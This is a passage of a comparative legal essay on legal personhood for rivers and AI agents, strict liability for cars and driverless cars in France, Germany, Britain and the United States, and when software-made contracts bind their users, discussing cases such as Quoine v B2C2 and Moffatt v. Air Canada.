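A court in a civil law country recognised a new legal person on its own authority, as the Cour de cassation had done with staff committees, while New Zealand, a common law country, used a statute. This differs from the textbook account, in which judges create law in common law systems and apply it in civil law ones. India is the exception, as a common law country where judges recognised the new legal person, but they had a precedent, since Indian courts have long treated Hindu idols as legal persons represented by a manager.

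The Indian ruling lasted less than four months. The Supreme Court suspended it in July 2017 at the request of the state government, which objected partly because the rivers flow through several states and partly because it was unclear whether flood victims could now sue the officials in charge. Colombia had avoided the question of liability by giving the Atrato rights without making it a plausible defendant. New Zealand's Act does give the Whanganui duties and liabilities, but it created an office of two people to act for the river, one nominated by the tribes and one by the Crown. It also set up a fund of NZ$30 million for the river's health.

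Alexander and colleagues argue that when a river is made a legal person, the person is strictly an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. A legislature can create and abolish that organisation without changing the river. On this view, a river resembles a company much more than a human being. An AI agent could become a legal person in the same way, but someone would have to receive the court papers, hold the money and decide whether to settle. The legal person would also need clear boundaries. A company has one entry in a register, whereas a single AI system may run as thousands of copies, or launch other agents to do part of a job and then shut them down.

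### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017, weeks before the New Zealand and Indian decisions, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study ways to compensate people injured by autonomous robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for manufacturers and users who paid into the fund, and registration numbers linking each robot to its fund. The resolution also raised the possibility that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

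The last idea drew most of the attention. In April 2018 more than 150 European specialists in AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against it. They considered three models. If robots were persons as humans are, they would have a claim to human rights. If they were persons as companies are, they would need humans to represent and direct them. A trust, in which one person manages property for another, would also leave a human ultimately responsible. The signatories also said that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. That objection is weaker now, because commercial AI tools routinely launch teams of agents on one instruction, as Mukherjee and Chang describe. But the argument that robots would need humans to direct them does not depend on how capable the robots are.

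The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reached a similar conclusion in November 2019, for more practical reasons. It reasoned that harm from autonomous systems can generally be traced to risks that existing persons took, and that where it cannot, giving those persons new duties is better than creating a new kind of person. An electronic person without assets would be useless to a claimant, while one with a fixed fund would cap compensation and lead claimants to try to hold the people behind it liable. In October 2020 Parliament itself dropped the idea and said that AI systems have no legal personality.

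Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, had meanwhile proposed a narrower status in a 2018 article on "digital legal subjects". He argued that software agents need only partial legal capacity, not full personhood, because they pursue other people's interests and not their own. Partial capacity would be enough for the law to treat them as acting on someone's behalf. An agent could then make a declaration for its user, or count as an assistant whose misconduct the user must answer for. German law already has a similar status, since the partnerships in the 2001 ruling had rights and duties without being a *juristische Person*. Under the proposal, German judges would also not have to extend section 831 to software by analogy.

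Teubner's solution would make the deployer pay even if nobody in its organisation had been careless, provided that the agent's conduct fell below the required standard. Judges would have to work out what that standard is for software. The expert group recommended much the same outcome without giving the agent any legal capacity. It said that a business that uses an autonomous system as it would use a human helper should be liable for the system as it would be for the helper. Once a court or legislature adopts that rule, it is unclear what partial capacity adds in a claim for damages. It may be more useful for contracts, where somebody has to have made a declaration.

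In England the question remains formally open. A July 2025 discussion paper on AI from the Law Commission, the statutory body advising on law reform in England and Wales, described legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical answer to gaps in liability. The commissioners doubted that current systems were advanced enough to justify it, but thought the pace of development made it worth discussing. They recommended no legislation.

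Several American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Mukherjee and Chang quote an Idaho law of 2022 under which AI "shall not be granted personhood", and cite a Utah law of 2024 to the same effect. Both laws also cover animals and natural features, so a river could not become a legal person there, as the Whanganui did in New Zealand. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and make owners and users responsible for harm that their AI systems cause. The federal courts are moving in the same direction. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court for the western states, has treated an AI agent as a tool and not a person.

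These statutes are quick and clear, but they settle a question that few claimants raise. If a stranger's AI agent deletes a Utah business's files, the business knows that it cannot sue the agent, and it presumably knew this before 2024. It still has to find out whether the developer, the deployer or the user is liable, and only a rule like Ohio's would establish that.

### A fund for victims or a shield for deployers

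The best argument for personhood is that the law could require each agent to hold a fund for compensating victims. Under fault liability, a victim gets nothing if everyone involved took reasonable care. With a fund, the victim could claim without proving that any human was careless. Roman law had something similar. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could give one a fund to trade with, called the *peculium*. Creditors could sue the master up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the transaction.

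The Roman arrangement also illustrates the main objection, because it protected masters as well as creditors. Suppose that an agent earns its deployer €300,000 a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing €10 million of damage. The expected damage is €500,000 a year, so a deployer who had to pay in full would be better off not running the agent. If the agent were a separate person with a fund of €1 million, and the deployer owed nothing more, the deployer's expected loss would be only €50,000 a year. The deployer would then gain €250,000 a year on average by running the agent, and if the damage occurred, the victims would recover a tenth of their losses.

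Supporters of personhood fairly reply that company law already permits this through thinly funded subsidiaries. An English private company can start with £1 of capital. Refusing personhood also does not stop the people behind an agent from denying that they foresaw what it did. A compulsory fund of €1 million would be better than an empty subsidiary. But a subsidiary has human directors, who have legal duties and can sometimes be personally liable, whereas an agent with its own legal personality might have nobody in that position.

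A legislature can also provide the benefit of a fund without granting personhood. It can require deployers to insure their agents, as it does with drivers, and make them strictly liable for anything above the insured sum. Victims would then have the benefit of the fund without the cap. If personhood left the deployer's liability untouched, it would do no harm, but it would add nothing that insurance could not provide. Teubner favoured a fund only where so many systems interact that nobody can identify one decision as the cause, and such a fund pays victims whether or not any machine is a person.

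The hardest case for opponents of AI personhood is an agent with money but no identifiable owner, such as one that keeps trading from a cryptocurrency account after its creator has disappeared. There is no deployer to sue or insure, and a registration scheme for electronic persons would probably miss this agent too, since nobody would have registered it. American courts have an older procedure for ownerless property, which Alexander and colleagues explain with the 1828 case of *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. When an owner is absent or unknown, a court can decide who is entitled to a thing in a case brought in name against the thing itself, without pretending that the thing did wrong. A court that could get control of the account might be able to pay the agent's victims from it on the same basis, without having to treat the agent as a person.

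## How did each system handle cars, and then driverless cars?

A car can nearly always be traced to a person through its number plate, unlike an AI agent trading from an abandoned account, which may have nobody behind it. Legislatures and courts had to decide whether that person should pay for harm even if they had not been careless, and how much of the cost the manufacturer should bear. They spent most of the twentieth century working this out for human drivers, and since about 2017 they have had to do it again for driverless cars.

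### How French judges made a rule out of one phrase

The French Civil Code of 1804 made people responsible for damage caused by things in their custody. The drafters probably meant this clause only to introduce the next articles, on animals and collapsing buildings. French judges read it that way for most of the nineteenth century, so anyone harmed by a machine had to prove somebody was at fault.

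The change began when a tugboat's boiler exploded because of a bad weld and killed a mechanic named Teffaine. On 16 June 1896 the Cour de cassation held the tug's owner liable as custodian of the boiler, even if the defect was hidden or the engine's builder was to blame. Two years later parliament set up a separate compensation scheme for accidents at work, which took over the cases the judges had devised the rule for. The rule became important again when motor traffic grew.

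In April 1925 a lorry overturned in Belfort and badly injured a girl called Lise Jand'heur. The appeal court in Besançon treated a lorry with a driver as only the driver's instrument, so the family had to prove the driver's fault. The Cour de cassation quashed that judgment in 1927 and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon, which sided with Besançon. On 13 February 1930 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation held that the custodian of a thing was liable for the harm it caused, whether or not a human hand was moving it and whether or not it had a defect. To avoid liability, the custodian had to prove an outside cause, such as force majeure (an event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted), and proof of careful conduct was not enough.

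This made it important to know who the custodian was. In 1941 the Cour de cassation defined custody as the use, direction and control of a thing, in a case where a thief had driven off in Dr Franck's car and fatally injured a postman. Franck still owned the car but had lost its use, direction and control, so he was no longer its custodian.

Different people can hold these powers at the same time. In a case decided on 5 January 1956, a cylinder of compressed oxygen had exploded during delivery. The carrier had possession of the cylinder but could not check its internal condition. The court told the lower judges to ask whether the holder of the cylinder had been able to prevent this kind of harm. If not, custody could remain with its supplier. Lawyers have since distinguished custody of a thing's structure, which may stay with its maker, from custody of its behaviour, which passes to the user.

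The distinction would suit AI developers and deployers fairly well if French courts accept that anyone can have custody of software. Courts have applied it mainly to things that explode, such as fizzy-drink bottles and television sets. It is awkward for victims, who must know whether the explosion came from inside the thing or from the way someone handled it before they know whom to sue.

French courts used to reduce the damages of careless pedestrians hit by cars, and victims and insurers argued over the percentages. On 21 July 1982, in a claim by a couple whom a driver named Desmares had knocked down, the Cour de cassation ended the practice. From then on, a victim's conduct would defeat the claim completely if it amounted to force majeure, and otherwise would make no difference. Some appeal courts refused to follow the ruling. Many French lawyers saw it as a deliberate provocation to parliament,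 which had not acted on reform proposals dating from the 1960s.

Parliament responded within three years with the law of 5 July 1985, named after the justice minister Robert Badinter. The driver and the custodian of a vehicle involved in an accident must compensate the victims, and cannot plead force majeure or blame a third party. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full for bodily injury unless their own fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Those under 16 or over 70 lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the harm. Drivers' own carelessness can still reduce what they receive. The insurer must normally make an offer within eight months of the accident.

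Once the Badinter law was in force, the Cour de cassation abandoned *Desmares* in 1987 and went back to reducing careless victims' damages in cases the law did not cover. The law excludes trains and trams running on their own tracks, so a careless pedestrian recovers in full after a collision with a bus but may lose part of the damages after a collision with a tram.

### German keepers and American manufacturers

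Germany legislated much earlier. Its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), makes the keeper of a car liable when its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper (*Halter*) is usually whoever runs the car at their own expense. The claimant does not have to prove fault, and today the only general defence is force majeure. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

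In return for strict liability, the Act caps what the keeper owes, currently at €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. The caps do not apply to a claimant who proves fault under the Civil Code. Until 2002, keepers could avoid liability under the Act by proving that the accident was unavoidable despite every care, and a victim who relied on strict liability alone could not claim for pain and suffering.

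American judges focused on the manufacturer instead. Donald MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not tested it properly. Under the older rule, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its own customer, here the dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Cardozo observed that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to foreseeable users if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when negligently made.

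MacPherson still had to prove negligence. The California Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck William Greenman on the forehead. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it puts a product on the market knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect in the product injures someone. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a similar rule in 1965, and most states followed.

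The law on drivers did not change in a comparable way. In most American states, as in England, a pedestrian who sues a driver must still prove that the driver was careless. Florida is a partial exception. In 1920 its Supreme Court classed the car as a dangerous instrumentality and made an owner who lends it liable for the borrower's negligence, even if the owner did nothing wrong. The pedestrian must still prove that the borrower drove carelessly.

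Germany was the quickest of the three, passing its statute when it had only some tens of thousands of motor vehicles. In France, Lise Jand'heur's case took nearly five years, and judges had been disagreeing about cars well before her accident. MacPherson's wheel broke in 1910, and his case took almost six years. The ruling bound only New York courts, and Massachusetts judges did not abandon the old contract rule until 1946.

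The French principle covered boilers, lorries and oxygen cylinders alike, but the judges kept changing its terms, and in 1987 they reversed a ruling only five years old. German law was more stable but narrower. Its judges would not extend strict liability by analogy, so every dangerous machine needed its own statute. In the United States, a pedestrian injured by a sound car with a careful driver may still have nobody to sue, whereas in France or Germany the insurer would normally pay.

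### Driver assistance and self-driving

Much confusion about driverless cars comes from using the word for systems that still need a driver. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out the scale of automation that engineers use, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road continuously. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without human help, so it needs no driver within its permitted conditions.

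Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road even while the car steers itself. The American crashes that have led to large verdicts mostly involve systems of this kind, while the European statutes on automated vehicles deal with Levels 3 and 4. Comparing the verdicts directly with the statutes would make the European legislatures look more generous, or the American juries harsher, than they are.

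### Germany: the keeper still pays

The German legislature regulated Level 3 driving in 2017. A person who switches the system on remains the driver in law even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over at once when the system prompts them, or when conditions obviously no longer suit the system. The car must record when the system was active and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps a court decide whether the human was too slow or the software failed.

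A further amendment in 2021 allowed Level 4 vehicles in areas approved by the authorities. Instead of a driver, the vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who need not watch it constantly but can switch it off or approve a manoeuvre when it gets stuck. The vehicle's keeper must maintain its systems and ensure that someone performs this role. A supervisor who neglects their duties is liable under the Civil Code's ordinary fault rule, so the claimant must prove fault, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault.

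Little changed for the victim. The keeper is liable as before, and according to the research service, a technical defect or a mistake by the automation does not generally count as force majeure, because it is part of the risk of running the vehicle. The legislature doubled the caps for automated driving to €10 million for harm to people and €2 million for property damage. It also made keepers liable for driverless shuttles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, although ordinary vehicles with the same limit remain exempt.

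Victims of a driverless car accident can also require the keeper to disclose stored data needed for their claim, and can claim directly against the insurer. The insurer and the manufacturer are then left to dispute what went wrong. The research service reports that insurers often fail to recover their money, because they have limited access to system data and find it hard to prove a software fault. This is still much better for victims, because the insurer has to investigate the software instead of them.

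Criminal responsibility is less clear. A Level 3 driver who ignores a request to take over can be prosecuted like any other careless driver. At Level 4 there is no driver, and ACE (2023), a German motoring club, asked who would be responsible for offences committed by such a car. A supervisor or engineer whose own carelessness causes a death could be guilty of negligent homicide, but Germany has no corporate criminal liability in the strict sense, so prosecutors cannot simply charge the manufacturer.

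The legislature has kept adjusting the scheme. The lower house, the Bundestag, passed its *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) on 26 March 2026, and the upper house approved it on 8 May. Among many other changes, the act replaces the confusing term "highly or fully automated driving" for Level 3 with "automated driving".

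### France: the manufacturer can be prosecuted

France left compensation to the Badinter law and changed the criminal rules. By default, drivers are criminally liable for the offences they commit while driving, under Legifrance's *Code de la route* (2022). In December 2019 parliament authorised the government to adapt this rule for automated vehicles. The government did so on 14 April 2021, and ecologie.gouv.fr's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021) summarises the measure in English.

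Under French law, the person behind the wheel is not criminally liable for how the car moves while an automated system is driving in accordance with its conditions of use, unless that person ignores a request to take over. If the car kills or injures someone while the system is in control, the manufacturer is criminally liable if prosecutors can prove it was at fault. France could make manufacturers liable in this way because its Penal Code, unlike Germany's, already applied to companies. A second set of rules, for driverless transport services on fixed routes or in fixed zones, was to take effect by 1 September 2022, according to the Automobile Club Association's *Véhicules autonomes*.

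A pedestrian's claim for damages does not depend on any of this. The Badinter law applies because a vehicle was involved, whoever or whatever was driving it. Drivers' own faults can reduce their compensation, but it is uncertain how far somebody who was lawfully watching a film in the driving seat counts as a driver for that purpose.

### Britain: the insurer pays, once the Act is working

British law had no keeper liability, so under ordinary negligence rules a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would have had to prove that a company was careless in designing or running its software. Parliament avoided this with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can reduce the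 payment if the victim was partly at fault.

The 2018 Act dealt only with compensation. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a system of authorisation and new legal roles. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that this will typically be the manufacturer or the software developer. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not doing so. They cannot be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives itself, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for the driving once the time allowed for taking over has run out. Vehicles that need no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator.

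If an authorised car jumps a red light, the regulator can therefore fine the company or restrict its authorisation, and nobody is convicted of careless driving. Company managers can commit an offence if the company withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false information. The Act also makes it a crime to market a driver-assistance system in a way likely to make people think the car can safely drive itself.

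Very little of this is in operation. The Act received royal assent on 20 May 2024, but vehicles cannot be authorised until the government settles the principles for judging whether they are safe enough. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 17 June 2026, announced a consultation on a draft. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft had ten principles, that the consultation was to close on 9 September 2026, and that full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. The compensation rule of 2018 has been in force since 2021, but it applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving.

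| System | Who compensates an injured pedestrian | Who risks punishment for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 3 | Keeper and insurer, without proof of fault | The driver, for failing to take over |
| Germany, Level 4 | Keeper and insurer, without proof of fault | No driver; a supervisor, keeper or engineer for their own fault |
| France | Driver or custodian, through the insurer, without proof of fault | The manufacturer if at fault; the driver after ignoring a request to take over |
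| Britain, from 2027 | Insurer, without proof of fault | The authorised company, mainly through regulatory penalties |

### America: one prosecution after Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the self-driving software was in control. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee responsible for watching the road and intervening, had been looking down at a phone.

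Arizona then had no statute on self-driving cars, only orders from its governor. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks. A year later prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. No court ruled on whether Uber had been careless.

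Vasquez might have done no better in Europe, because the French and British protections are for people using an approved system that allows them to look away. Uber's car was an unfinished prototype, and Vasquez was there because it might make mistakes. The more striking difference is that French prosecutors have a specific provision under which to consider charging the manufacturer.

American prosecutors have since charged a driverless taxi company over a false report, though not over the injury itself. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. Cruise later admitted that it had sent federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

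State legislatures have meanwhile filled in some of the traffic rules. Since 2019, a Florida statute has treated an engaged automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, even with nobody on board. But a driving system is not a legal person and cannot pay a fine. California has tried to solve that problem with a law that lets police, from July 2026, send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

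### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest American verdict in this area involved a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

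McGee was careless, and Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The claimants replied that Tesla had sold a system that drivers would predictably trust too much, and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

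The two compensatory sums, $42.6 million in all, cover only Tesla's share of the losses, which implies that the jury valued the total at about $129 million. Roughly $86 million of that corresponded to McGee's share of the blame. Tesla did not have to cover it because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw the verdict out. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarizes the briefs that business groups filed in support of Tesla in July. They object that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt features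 that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, also filed a brief supporting reversal.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the site Electrek, describes this request and also reports that a bill to restrict manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026.

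The business groups object that a court that punishes a manufacturer for leaving out a feature may be setting a safety standard that no regulator has adopted and that the next jury may reject. But an industry's usual practice can be careless, and common law courts have long declined to treat it as conclusive proof of reasonable care. The punitive award is harder to defend on grounds of predictability, because Tesla could not have known before the trial whether a one-third share of the blame would cost it $43 million or $243 million.

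### One collision in Hamburg and Tampa

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking. The pedestrian's losses come to 3 million euros or dollars, and a court finds the pedestrian 20 per cent to blame.

In Hamburg, the taxi company is the taxi's keeper. The pedestrian claims from the company's insurer and has to show only that the taxi's operation caused the injury. The court reduces the damages by 20 per cent for the pedestrian's own fault, to €2.4 million, well below the €10 million cap. It is up to the insurer and the manufacturer to work out whether the software misread the scene or a sensor failed.

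In Tampa the pedestrian has to show why the company should pay. The company may have maintained the taxi badly or run its service carelessly, or the car or its software may have been defective. Proving a defect can take experts and access to the company's records, though Florida law helps somewhat. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a state appeals court kept a presumption of defect when it upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded. The pedestrian could also invoke the old rule on dangerous instrumentalities, but that rule makes an owner liable for a negligent driver, and how it applies without a driver is unsettled. The award is $2.4 million if any of these arguments succeeds and nothing if they all fail.

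Suppose instead that the car is privately owned and has a Level 2 system, and that its owner was looking at a phone. In Hamburg the answer hardly changes. The owner is both keeper and driver, and the insurer owes €2.4 million. In Tampa the driver's carelessness is easy to prove, but a jury might assign 20 per cent of the blame to the pedestrian, 50 to the driver and 30 to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then owe $900,000 and the driver $1.5 million. The pedestrian would receive the driver's share only if the driver had the money or enough insurance, and Florida has traditionally not required most motorists to insure against injuring other people.

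However, assuming equal losses makes the German result look better than it is. German courts award much less than American juries for pain and bereavement, and they do not award punitive damages. The Florida claimant is more likely to get nothing but could win far more, and a manufacturer has more reason to fear a Florida jury than a German insurer that cannot prove a software fault.

### Speed and consistency the second time

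Germany had a statute on Level 3 driving before the death in Tempe, and one on Level 4 by 2021. France's rules were in force by 2022. Britain passed its Act early, in 2018, but it probably won't be usable until 2027. In Florida, more than seven years after the crash in Key Largo, there is still no binding rule on how far a manufacturer is liable when a driver trusts its system too much. Even the Eleventh Circuit's decision will not bind Florida's state courts, because the claim rests on state law, and the Florida Supreme Court has the final say on that.

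But Germany could move quickly more easily because it had so little to regulate. The research service reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems, then announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them because of high costs and weak demand. Level 4 vehicles in Germany mostly run in trials. In its explanation of the 2021 amendment, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* assumed that private individuals would not soon be keepers of such vehicles. German judges have had few opportunities to find weak points in these rules. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities since 2020, and courts there are dealing with injuries.

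Germany and France also have the more coherent rules on compensation, mainly because of choices they made long before driving software existed. Both had tied liability to keeping a car or having custody of it, so a pedestrian can still claim when the car has no driver. In Britain, someone hit by a self-driving car will claim from its insurer without proving fault, while someone hit by a human driver on the same crossing must prove negligence. Parliament had a good reason for this, since a self-driving car has no driver whose mistakes a witness could describe, but the difference means that people with the same injuries will have different rights.

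In Florida, by contrast, a person hit by a driverless taxi may have a harder claim to prove than a person hit by a distracted human driver. Phone records or a witness can usually prove the driver's carelessness, but the person hit by the taxi may have to find an error in its software.

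## When does a contract made by software bind its user?

Unlike liability for an injury, a contract requires two parties to agree. When one company's software orders supplies from another's, nobody at either company may know about the deal, so it is not obvious who agreed to it. Courts and legislatures in both civil law and common law countries treat the people or companies using the software as having agreed. They are much less certain what should happen when the software makes a deal that its user would never have made.

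### Agreement without a human

Common law courts could at first deal easily with contracts made through machines because they judge agreement by what a party's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person, whatever the party privately intended. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a car park's ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. A 2026 Solicitors Journal overview of liability for AI agents traces the modern approach to this case.

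In 2007 the English High Court applied similar reasoning to software that issued insurance policies. A broker typed in the customer's details, and the program calculated a price and produced a policy without referring the risk back to the insurer. The insurer had set the criteria beforehand, so the policy bound it even while it did not know the policy existed.

Declarations of intent form contracts under the German Civil Code, which raises the question of whether a person must intend something at the time. The Federal Court of Justice addressed this question in *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012). In September 2009 a man booked two return flights from Dresden to Larnaca on an airline's website. He did not yet know who would travel with him, so he typed "noch unbekannt" (not yet known) as the second passenger's first name and surname. The site warned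 that names could not be changed after booking. The system nevertheless confirmed a seat for "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and collected €365.42 for both passengers. When the man phoned to supply the name, the airline refused to accept it, and he flew alone.

The two lower courts dismissed his claim for a refund. The appeal court thought that the airline could treat "noch unbekannt" as the passenger's name, so there was a contract to carry a person called that. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed on 16 October 2012. It held that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system, and that a court must read the declaration as a human recipient could in good faith understand it, not as the system would process it. A human at the airline would have seen that the customer wanted to name someone later, and the customer should have understood from the warning that the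 airline did not allow this. The two sides' messages matched word for word, but they had not agreed on who would fly, so there was no contract for the second seat and the airline had to return €182.71.

The judges decided this under sections 133 and 157 of the code, the existing general clauses on interpreting declarations and contracts, and treated the booking system as a means of communication. They also rejected the man's claim for compensation for denied boarding because he had no confirmed booking for the second passenger.

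### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a harder case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the leading common law decision on mistakes in automated trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program, which lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing normal orders. The market gradually emptied.

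B2C2, a trading firm, used a program written almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen. He had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April Quoine's platform calculated that two customers who had been trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

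Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other actually knows of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms, because both sides' programs had worked as designed. The customers' mistake was to assume that the platform would not fail. To decide whether B2C2 had known of any mistake, the majority looked to the knowledge of its programmer, because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority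 also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, so that a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot plead ignorance.

The next question was whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and had acted to take advantage of the mistake. He had not; he had set the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had thought a sale at that price unlikely.

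Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and his test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have suspected a fault, as Boonen did when he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades because no third party had yet acquired rights in the bitcoin and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

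The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This reasoning makes automated trades more certain, but it favours a programmer who gives little thought to who might pay an absurd price. Lord Mance's test avoids this and gives the fairer result on these facts, since almost anyone would recognise a price 250 times the market rate as an error. Its weakness is that traders could not easily predict how a court would treat a less extreme price, such as three times the market rate.

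The two systems ruled about equally quickly. The German ruling came just over three years after the booking, and the Singapore ruling came two years and ten months after the trades. *Quoine* binds only Singapore's courts, so an English judge could prefer Lord Mance's view.

### A chatbot's promise

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is narrower than the rule people often cite it for, that companies must keep their chatbots' promises. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the website gave the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after the journey. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the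 90 days and received no refund.

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given Moffatt false information on which Moffatt reasonably relied. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The member found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

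Since the claim succeeded in negligence, the tribunal did not decide whether the 90-day promise had become a term of the contract. Negligence requires carelessness, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability in negligence, but thorough testing would not excuse breaking a contractual promise. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. No court has to follow the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, the Irish-based private law scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar disputes.

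### Rules written in advance

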